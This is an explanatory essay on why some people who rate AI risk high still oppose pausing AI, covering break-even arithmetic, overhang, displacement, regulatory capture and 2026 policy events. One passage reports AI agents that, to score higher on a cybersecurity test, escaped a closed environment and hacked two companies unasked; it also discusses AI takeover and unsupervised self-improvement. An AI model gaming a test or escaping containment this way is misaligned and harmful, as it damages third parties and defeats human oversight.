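# Why some people who rate AI risk high oppose pausing AI: overhang, less careful rivals and regulatory capture

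## How a high estimate of AI risk can fit with opposition to a pause

An AI pause would halt the training of AI systems more capable than today's, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Companies train a model by running data through thousands of specialised chips. Larger training runs and better methods have so far produced more capable models. People have campaigned for a pause since 2023, usually because they fear that future systems could escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon, before anyone knows how to prevent it.

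Many people who think AI is dangerous still oppose pausing it. Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on a pause among forecasters and campaigners worried about human extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that everyone involved thought AI dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse.

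Someone can believe there is a 30% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and still oppose a pause without being inconsistent, insincere or indifferent to the danger. The 30% is their estimate of the risk on the present course. Whether to support a pause depends on how that risk compares with the risk after an attempted pause, which could fail.

### The break-even point

As an illustration, suppose a person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% if nobody attempts a pause. They think the chance would fall to 15% if a pause held long enough for safety research to catch up. But they think it would rise to 40% if the attempt failed because the pause collapsed early or important developers ignored it.

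Let *p* be the probability that the attempt works. The risk after an attempt is then 15% × *p* + 40% × (1 − *p*), or 40% − 25% × *p*, which is below 30% only if *p* is above 0.4. Two people who accept these risk figures can therefore disagree about a pause. Someone who thinks the attempt has a 50% chance of working should favour it, because it lowers the risk from 30% to 27.5%. Someone who thinks it has a 30% chance should oppose it, because it raises the risk to 32.5%.

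In general form:

break-even *p* = (risk if the pause fails − risk with no pause) ÷ (risk if the pause fails − risk if the pause works)

With the figures above, that is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. Dividing all three risks by ten, to 3%, 1.5% and 4%, still gives 40%, because the answer depends only on the proportions between the risks, not on their overall size.

Two qualifications favour supporters of a pause. Risk cannot exceed 100%, so for someone who estimates it at 90%, a failed pause can add at most 10 percentage points. If a working pause would halve that risk to 45%, the break-even chance of success is at most 10 ÷ 55, or about 18%. A pause also has drawbacks outside this calculation, such as delayed medical advances, but these matter less when the risk is large. A high estimate of the risk therefore strengthens the case for a pause but does not settle it.

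The harms of a pause can include catastrophes. Alexander estimated about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, and over a 50% chance that a world that never gets AI ends in mass death or social collapse within a century. On those estimates, a permanent ban would do more harm than good, but a short, well-aimed pause could still be worthwhile, which is roughly what Alexander concluded.

### Where overhang, displacement and capture enter

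People who fear AI and oppose a pause rely mainly on three premises, and each one changes a particular term in the calculation.

Overhang is the gap between the capability AI has and what developers could quickly reach if a restriction ended. Chips keep improving while large training runs are halted, so developers could make up the missed progress in one jump afterward, with less chance to find and fix faults along the way. Displacement happens when a careful developer or country slows down and loses its lead to a less careful one that does not. Both are reasons to think a failed pause is worse than no pause, so both raise the 40% risk assigned to a failed pause. If together they push it to 50%, the break-even chance of success rises from 40% to 57%. If neither effect exists, a failed pause leaves the risk at 30%, where it started, and the break-even point is zero, so any chance of success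 would justify an attempt, leaving aside other drawbacks.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It lowers *p*. If the largest companies shape the terms of a pause, those terms might bind their smaller competitors without restricting the most dangerous training runs, and the pause would not work. The break-even point stays at 40%, but a person who would otherwise have given the pause an even chance of working might now give it 30%, and therefore oppose it.

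The division is slightly too simple, because even a pause that everybody observes must end eventually, and a jump in capability may follow. Overhang can therefore raise the 15% as well. If it rises to 20%, the break-even point is already 50%.

No government has yet halted AI training, so all of these inputs are judgements. David Manheim, who argued in the 2023 debate for a halt until a regulator was in place, came away convinced that the vast majority of the differences were about predictions and few were about values. One would expect this if the participants disagreed over the terms of a calculation like this one. But Manheim also noticed that the participants who were optimistic about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) were the ones against pausing. Some of the opposition in that debate therefore came from people who rated the risk lower, and whose views were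 consistent with opposing a pause.

### The proposals people oppose

People use the word "pause" for several proposals, and the three risks and the chance of success depend on the proposal. An objection that is decisive against one may not apply to another.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt. Scott Alexander recounts on Astral Codex Ten that the organisers of the 2023 debate could find nobody to argue for it, although many participants had signed the letter. Most of them expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the halt might have stopped nothing, and the companies that cared most about safety were the most likely to obey it. Alexander describes a more careful variant, the "surgical pause", in which the leading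 developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less time than their lead over the next rival. A country two years ahead could stop for nearly two years and still be first. The risk of being overtaken by rivals is therefore a weak objection to this design, but the design requires knowing when AI is about to become dangerous and how long the lead is.

An indefinite halt has no end date and lasts until certain conditions are met. The best-known version is a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories when the call came out on 22 October 2025, and Center for AI Safety's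 *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. Such a halt could last long enough to be useful, but it would be hard to maintain. As training methods and ordinary computers improve, the equipment a government would have to control shrinks over the decades from a data centre towards a laptop.

The objections to a pause also depend on who stops. In a unilateral stop, one company or country halts alone, and the displacement objection applies fully if the stop lasts longer than its lead. Some opponents of a general pause do not rule out a unilateral stop. Amodei, for example, writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Under a treaty, several countries halt together on terms they can check. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that this would involve a ban on models above some threshold of computing power, monitoring of advanced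 chips, and a refusal to export those chips to countries outside the agreement. Displacement could then come from non-members and cheats, but the main objection is that governments will never reach such an agreement or will fail to enforce it. A person can therefore consistently oppose a unilateral stop and support a treaty.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. AI companies have used the word in this sense since July 2026, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a working definition: moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability arrive in a given jurisdiction. The policy writer Anton Leicht regards a pause as a blunder and pacing as something governments should prepare for. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, separates three ways of doing it:

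- Input limits cut the computing power and other resources that go into developing AI.
- Safety gates are standards that a developer must meet before going further.
- Speed limits cap how much progress developers may make in a given period.

The difference between pacing and a pause is smaller than the terms suggest. A safety gate that no model can pass is in effect a conditional pause. An input limit moves chips from research to serving customers, but the chips remain available for a large training run as soon as the limit ends. It can therefore also create an overhang, though a smaller one than a pause would.

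Ordinary safety rules, such as mandatory testing, audits and incident reports, don't have to be designed to slow AI development. Leicht warns against confusing them with pacing, since a person can support one and reject the other. The overhang argument hardly applies to these rules, because training continues. The concern about losing ground to less careful rivals applies only to the extent that compliance takes a company's time or money. Regulatory capture matters most here, because the rules depend on an ongoing relationship between regulators and the companies they supervise. Amodei opposes a pause but has asked for legislation requiring companies to assess the risks of their models.

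### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

Thousands of scientists, business people and others signed the March 2023 letter. For the next three years, pressure to slow down came mostly from outside the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026, people inside those companies also began calling for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* begins its account on 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, the company disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause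 in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes the company's call for a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily, or at least to slow down.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had tried to score higher on a cybersecurity test by escaping a closed environment, reaching the open internet and hacking at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The incident revived the debate because nobody had asked the agents to attack those companies, and because a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused catastrophic damage, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

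OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, a unilateral stop of a sort. A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the wording. The signatories said society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which was less than the headlines implied. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said no company or country would do so alone because of competitive pressure, which is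 the displacement premise, used here to support coordinated restraint.

The sponsors of three state laws called the agents' behaviour that summer a warning shot in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September. Amodei's essay, published the same month, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei specified that pacing does not mean halting training. Altman took the same position, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

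The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves and refers only vaguely to future laws. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump's opposition to regulation had already made it hard for Congress to agree. In late November there was still no consensus bill. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a New York Times report, blames rivalry between committees. The proposals include the FRONTIER Act, whose bipartisan sponsors want an Office of AI Security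 inside the Commerce Department.

The White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). As of early December 2026, no federal law or treaty limits how fast American companies may advance. Leicht expects such limits soon, with or without a deal with China, and fears that politicians without a worked-out method of pacing AI development will choose a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

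## The case against a pause made by people who fear AI

On 17 September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Amodei said he hated the term "p(doom)", but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10–20% and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These figures are only loosely comparable because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

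In January 2026 Amodei was still warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage without quick intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But in November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". On this reading, the 25% mostly reflects the chance that people choose badly.

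Amodei compares a pause with careful, slower development rather than with the present race. If slower development alone would cut a 30% risk to 10%, for example, a pause that cut it to 15% would be the worse choice, even though it would halve the risk.

### Pacing in place of a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Only the first relies on one of the three premises, displacement, which it applies to countries.

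Amodei instead proposes the three-step plan of September 2026, whose steps need not come strictly in order. In the first step, outside evaluators from an organisation such as the nonprofit METR would have roughly the same access as an employee at each frontier developer, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, so it needs government support. In the third step, the US would seek to coordinate with authoritarian governments while keeping its export controls.

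The November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Its most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next generation. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled these measures in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and estimated that they would delay AI progress by weeks to months. If the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial version, if kept in place throughout, would delay these milestones by about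 two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are very uncertain.

Whether a few months is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is, and Amodei's critics doubt him most on this point. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the US lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

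Amodei's position depends more on his belief that AI can be developed safely than on the argument about China. A verified Chinese halt would remove only one of his three reasons for continuing. But by his own account, Anthropic would stop, regardless of what China did, if he lost confidence that anyone could build AI safely. He also treats the Chinese threat as manageable. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

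Amodei does not cite regulatory capture as a reason to oppose a pause. He wants federal safety law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had already called in June for binding audits of frontier models.

### Badly designed pauses

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a much wider range in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers stayed on roughly the same path and built transformative AI soon. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

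Karnofsky supported, in principle, a more extensive pause than most campaigners ask for. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop general improvements in AI, the building of the chips most useful for large training runs, and the research on algorithms that feeds into both. It would resume only in steps that carried negligible catastrophic risk, and the whole process might take decades.

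He worried that campaigning might produce a "partial pause" instead. If only some countries stopped, researchers might move to the others. A temporary ban on large training runs might let chips and methods keep improving, so that progress would be much faster than normal once the ban ended. Or a law might have so many loopholes that compliance was in effect voluntary, and cautious people would leave the field while everyone else raced ahead. The second worry is overhang, and the other two are forms of displacement.

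Karnofsky thought a US law banning training runs above a computing threshold would probably be good, provided it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risk. He held this view even if the law began with weak enforcement, had no foreign counterpart and did nothing about chips or algorithms. He expected a bad result from executive orders that were patchily enforced, also did nothing about chips or algorithms, and would probably be overturned by the next administration.

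He favoured one of the two examples, although both leave room for overhang and displacement. They differ mainly in how long the measure would last and how seriously other governments would take it. He hoped the law would persuade those governments that the threat was real, which might later lead to the missing enforcement. He said he had very low confidence in this judgement.

In the meantime, he promoted the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to stop if its models reach a specified level of danger before the matching safeguards are ready. He expected people to agree on such conditions even if they disagreed about the size of the risk, and he wanted regulation to eventually be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

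He has since moved further from a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version, and Karnofsky led its development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped an earlier commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky defended the change in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that things might be different if there were strong, broad political will to slow AI as much as safety required. Without it, he feared that "overreaching" could be harmful. A change in public opinion could therefore lead him to support a pause again.

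Several years ago, well before the events of 2026, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave three reasons against trying to slow AI. The first was that computing would get cheaper and algorithms would improve during a slowdown, making it easier for a later misaligned system to take over. The second was that restrictions would probably fall hardest on the developers who care most about safety. For example, a rule aimed at companies that say they are building general AI could miss a rival that describes the same product as a tool. The third, a personal one, was that Shah's own limited resources seemed better used on good alignment techniques than on trying to prevent the technology.

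In 2022 Scott Alexander worried that slowing AI would let less careful competitors win an arms race, but by 2023 he had come to support a short, well-targeted pause.

### Pausing at the wrong time

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. As evidence he quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. Patel objected to a pause, according to Tech Times' *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He asked, "Pause to do what?" and wrote, "I think pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover."

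Patel gave no probability in that exchange, but he clearly took the danger seriously. He said he would support a pause shortly before an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve their successors ever faster. Its purpose would be to make sure those systems were well monitored, reliably aligned and able to align the next ones. An earlier pause would be hard to sustain, and computing infrastructure would keep accumulating while it lasted.

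People who make this argument assume that governments can pause AI only once. Suppose the pause lasts a year. If safety researchers would learn twice as much from a year with the models of 2028 as from a year with today's, pausing now wastes half the benefit, and the chips that accumulate during the pause make the following years more dangerous. The case for waiting depends on overhang, on better models being much more useful for safety research, and on people recognising the right moment and being able to stop when it comes.

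One argument for delaying a pause has weakened. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying alignment in such simple models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Karnofsky, however, wrote at the time that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing systems. Amodei now calls models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight, so by his own account a lack of suitable models to study is no longer a reason to continue AI development at full speed.

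A remaining version of the argument is that AI of about human level could do much of the safety research itself without yet being catastrophically dangerous. Dickens (2026) rejects this view in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. He grants that an international halt is difficult at any time, but expects it to be more difficult later. If he is right, people who wait for the best moment to pause may be unable to do so by then.

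Patel's chosen moment may also be near. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said on Patel's podcast in November that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Later that month Patel said that he too had argued that extreme superintelligence could come soon. On that timetable, he and Sanders disagree about the permanent ban and, by a matter of months, about timing.

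His guest on that later episode, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, also thinks it is too early to pause, but for a different reason. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a software-driven intelligence explosion in the next three years. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's figure is for very rapid progress, and the chance of a catastrophe in that period would be lower. Someone who accepted Kokotajlo's figure would need a different argument to reach Erdil's conclusion.

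### A pause that never ends

Some opponents fear that AI progress would stay slow long after a pause ended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026) accepts a "moderate" existential risk but thinks never building superintelligence would be worse. The blogger argues that AI progress depends on steadily cheaper computing and a surge of investment, and that only the investment explains its present speed. On this view, a pause would frighten investors away, and if the money did not come back, progress would depend on the slow improvement of chips.

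This is hard to reconcile with the overhang argument, because if investment collapses, companies buy fewer chips during the pause and less capability builds up to be released when it ends. Both dangers can be real, but mostly in different futures, so counting both at full weight overstates the combined risk.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that governments would be reluctant to end a pause because a restart might bring a sudden jump in capability, and that the jump would become larger the longer they waited. He gave a 10–50% chance that society would impose restrictions that had no fixed end date and delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. There is a precedent in Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

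Because training keeps getting cheaper, Barnett also thought that holding out for more than a few decades might require a global police state. Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, opposed even an achievable worldwide pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*, since a global government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. (Belrose also argued that a pause would lead to a faster takeoff.)

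Belrose and Barnett feared AI less than the people above. Belrose's last stated estimate of the risk was low, and Barnett found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract to justify such drastic measures. But Barnett agreed that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state. Someone who already believes in a large, near-term risk can therefore accept all of Barnett's reasoning about enforcement and still favour a pause.

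In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who has long argued for slowing AI, finds it hard to understand the fear that a pause would become permanent. She compares people with this fear to someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. She argues that later generations are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. This is a persuasive reply to the fear that AI would never be built, but less so to the fear of a thirty-year delay, during which many people now alive would die.

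Those deaths are the subject of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when launching superintelligence would best serve people already living. In his simplest calculation, a person can expect to live *L* more years without superintelligence and *H* more years if it arrives safely. Launching it raises their life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − *L*/*H*. If *L* is 40 and *H* is 1,000, that limit is 96%.

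Bostrom does not recommend acting on a number like that. He also varies the calculation by making each extra year of life worth less than the last, discounting the future, and changing how fast safety research lowers the risk. These changes can favour waiting longer. If it became clear that ordinary medical research would soon slow ageing by 90%, waiting 50 years for safer AI might be sensible, because most people would live to see it. Critics reply that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The calculation also gives no weight to people not yet born, who would lose the most from extinction. So the benefits of AI can make a high risk acceptable only to someone with a particular view of whose interests count.

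### Putting the premises together

Overhang, displacement and capture make a stronger case together than separately, and an example with invented figures shows how they interact. Someone puts the risk at 30% without a pause. At first they think an attempted pause has a 50% chance of working, that success would halve the risk, and that failure would leave it unchanged. Then they accept that overhang adds five percentage points to the risk whether the pause works or fails, that displacement adds another ten if it fails, and that capture cuts the chance of success from 50% to 30%.

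| Premises that hold | Chance the pause works | Risk if it works | Risk if it fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Capture only | 30% | 15% | 30% | 25.5% |
| Overhang only | 50% | 20% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Displacement only | 50% | 15% | 40% | 27.5% |
| Overhang and capture | 30% | 20% | 35% | 30.5% |
| Overhang and displacement | 50% | 20% | 45% | 32.5% |
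| Displacement and capture | 30% | 15% | 40% | 32.5% |
| All three | 30% | 20% | 45% | 37.5% |

With these numbers, no premise is enough by itself to justify opposing the pause, but any two are. Someone who held all three would therefore be right to keep opposing it even if a critic completely refuted overhang, and there may be no single argument that convinced them. If the displacement effect were larger, that premise alone could justify opposing the pause.

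Few of the opponents described here make all three arguments, though, and hardly any of those who fear AI rely on regulatory capture. Karnofsky came nearest: he worried that governments might write the companies' own policies into law, but thought that risk fairly low. Shah relies on overhang and displacement. If both arguments failed, Shah would still have a personal reason to work on alignment rather than on slowing AI, but no argument against other people's efforts to slow it. If chips stopped accumulating, Patel would have less reason to save a pause for later, but would still want to know what it was for. A reliable guarantee that development would restart would remove wolajacy's main objection.

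The displacement premise can also support a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Like Amodei, Christiano worries about China, but he fears that it would steal an American superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, leaving American companies unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He therefore wants those companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

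## The case that a high risk calls for stopping

Christiano would hold back one kind of research until companies can protect it. Other people who rate the danger about as high want to stop AI development altogether, or slow it by years. Most of them accept that governments could bungle a pause, but don't think that is reason enough to oppose one.

Grace (2022) made an early version of the case for stopping in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had noticed that people who feared extinction would spend a decade and a half on the technical problem of making superintelligence safe, and took its difficulty as a reason to work harder. Yet they dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious because the politics were hard.

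Grace also disputed that holding back a valuable technology would be unusual. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks these would make a country more competitive. That advantage would take a generation to appear, while a lead in AI could bring one within months. Her examples are therefore better evidence that governments can restrain companies than that rival governments will restrain themselves.

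### Too much regulation and too little

By November 2026 Grace was putting the case more strongly, calling the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it. She reasoned that too much regulation delays a technology that people can still build later, while too little could kill everyone. She also expects badly written rules mostly to slow development by accident, which she regards as a mistake in the right direction.

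Grace argued in her 2022 essay that people can slow a broad activity without understanding it, though they would need to understand a particular technology to speed it up, because there are many more ways to make a thing work badly than to make it work well. For example, public dislike of genetic engineering can hold it back even if most people don't know how it works. Grace offered this as her impression and did not try to measure how often clumsy rules slow an activity.

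In the break-even calculation, this argument implies that a failed pause leaves the risk at 30% or slightly lower, so any chance of success justifies an attempt. It answers the worry about ignorant regulators fairly well, but it is weaker against overhang and displacement, which both involve uneven slowing. A rule that delays every developer by a year gains a year, but one that delays only the developers who obey it, or delays training while chip production continues, may gain much less time and still change who leads or how large the next jump in capability is.

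Grace responds to the fear of losing a race by arguing that racing to build something deadly is different from an arms race. In one of her models, two players each decide whether to build AI. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if either builds, a catastrophe may occur with probability *q*, in which case both players lose ten units instead. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*q* on average, compared with zero if neither builds. If the other player is building anyway, building too is worth −1 − 10*q*, compared with −10 for holding back.

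Grace sets *q* at 50%. Each player should then copy the other, building if the other builds and holding back if the other holds back. With the same payoffs, each should build whatever the other does if *q* is below 45%, and neither should build if it is above 90%. The units are invented, and Grace notes that the real loss from extinction is not ten times the cost of building AI. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 units, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%. The 90% threshold would stay the same, because once one player is building, the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the other joins in. So in this model, a high estimate of the risk is a strong reason to seek an agreement but a poor reason to stop alone.

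Another of Grace's models gives some support to one side stopping alone. Players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each player's safety work is half as useful to the other as to itself. In one case, a player whose rival is racing all-out should put everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of winning from 50% to zero, because making the eventual winner safer is worth more than that chance. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom in this example, so the result does not depend on extreme pessimism. The model assumes, however, that the winner uses the loser's safety research.

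### A plan for the worst cases

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) in a personal capacity. He uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He argues that safety research takes time, and that in some futures developers will not have enough time unless they slow down. In his view, people who accept that such futures are realistic but still reject restraint are in effect planning "to die" in those futures.

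This is a serious problem for anyone who rejects all restraint, but few of the opponents described so far do. Amodei, Patel and Karnofsky have each named conditions under which they would stop or support a pause. Carlsmith also concedes in a footnote that restraint makes things worse in some futures. Someone who thinks those futures are more likely is choosing between two dangers, which is different from having no plan.

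The challenge gives stronger support to what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", giving governments and companies the ability to slow development if the evidence gets worse. Until it is used, this ability creates no overhang and doesn't reduce a careful developer's lead. An opponent of a pause today can consistently support this preparation, as Leicht does. Someone who rates the risk high would find it much harder to justify opposing both the pause and the preparation.

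Carlsmith also estimates how much delay would be worthwhile if a pause worked perfectly. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points, counting the future of humanity, or roughly 1 point, counting only people now alive. Both reductions are small compared with a 30% risk from AI. Carlsmith expects each year of a pause to lower the risk by enough for at least the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

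He therefore disagrees with campaigners who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling. He also disagrees with those who demand something close to a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because the last small reductions in risk may not be worth the wait.

### How the objections can support a wider pause

Supporters of a pause can accept that overhang, less careful rivals and regulatory capture are real problems and still favor a pause. In their view, these are faults of particular designs that a better design would fix. If chips pile up during a halt, governments should restrict chips as well. If rivals would race ahead, a treaty should include them. If companies would bend complicated rules in their favor, the limit should be simple enough to leave them little room to do so.

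This reply is strongest against objections to a unilateral stop. Some campaigners want every AI company to halt immediately, whatever its competitors do, while the campaigners pursue a general halt through politics. Critics call this "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, objects that trailing companies would catch up and the leaders would lose the advantage that lets them be cautious. Decker sees no realistic path to human extinction from AI for at least three years. Scott Alexander, who is more worried, also rejects a unilateral stop. But he supports a much wider kind of restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* favours a plan built around a joint regulatory regime between governments.

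Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, used to favour narrow technical rules, but he now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs because lobbying by AI companies blocked those rules for years. He explained the change at a conference in November 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*. Companies could still sell access to existing models and train specialised ones, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold.

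Companies that could block narrow rules might also block a broad one. Hendrycks is counting on voters. He thinks their strong feelings about AI in the US midterm elections have given politicians more room to act.

A simple limit is also easier to check. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a set of proposals for American rules. The easiest to carry out is a temporary full pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Ideally, the group would cap risk instead, letting companies continue as long as independent assessors judged that they were creating, for example, less than a 1% existential risk per month. But it considers this system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because such judgements are subjective.

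However, simple limits go out of date. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that improved methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, after a little over two years, a training run using one-tenth of the legal limit would match what a run at the limit could achieve at the start. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but governments would still have to keep lowering the limit, which would give companies a reason to lobby whoever decided how far to lower it.

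### Three designs

The most restrictive design comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above certain computing thresholds, track AI chips and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer. The treaty would remain in force until developers could build superintelligence safely.

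The draft treaty addresses overhang by restricting research into better methods as well as training, and it includes the main rivals so that development doesn't simply move to them. Companies would find it hard to weaken its computing thresholds, but its research ban would require officials to decide which work was dangerous. Its drafters admit that it would give up the American lead, could leak secrets through inspections and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they think fewer than the present course does. The treaty could also collapse, and AI development could still restart faster than normal because ordinary computing would have improved in the meantime.

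*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a long delay followed by a managed arrival of superintelligence. It presents this proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as a story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments moves the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the story, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the two powers accept "mutually assured compute destruction".

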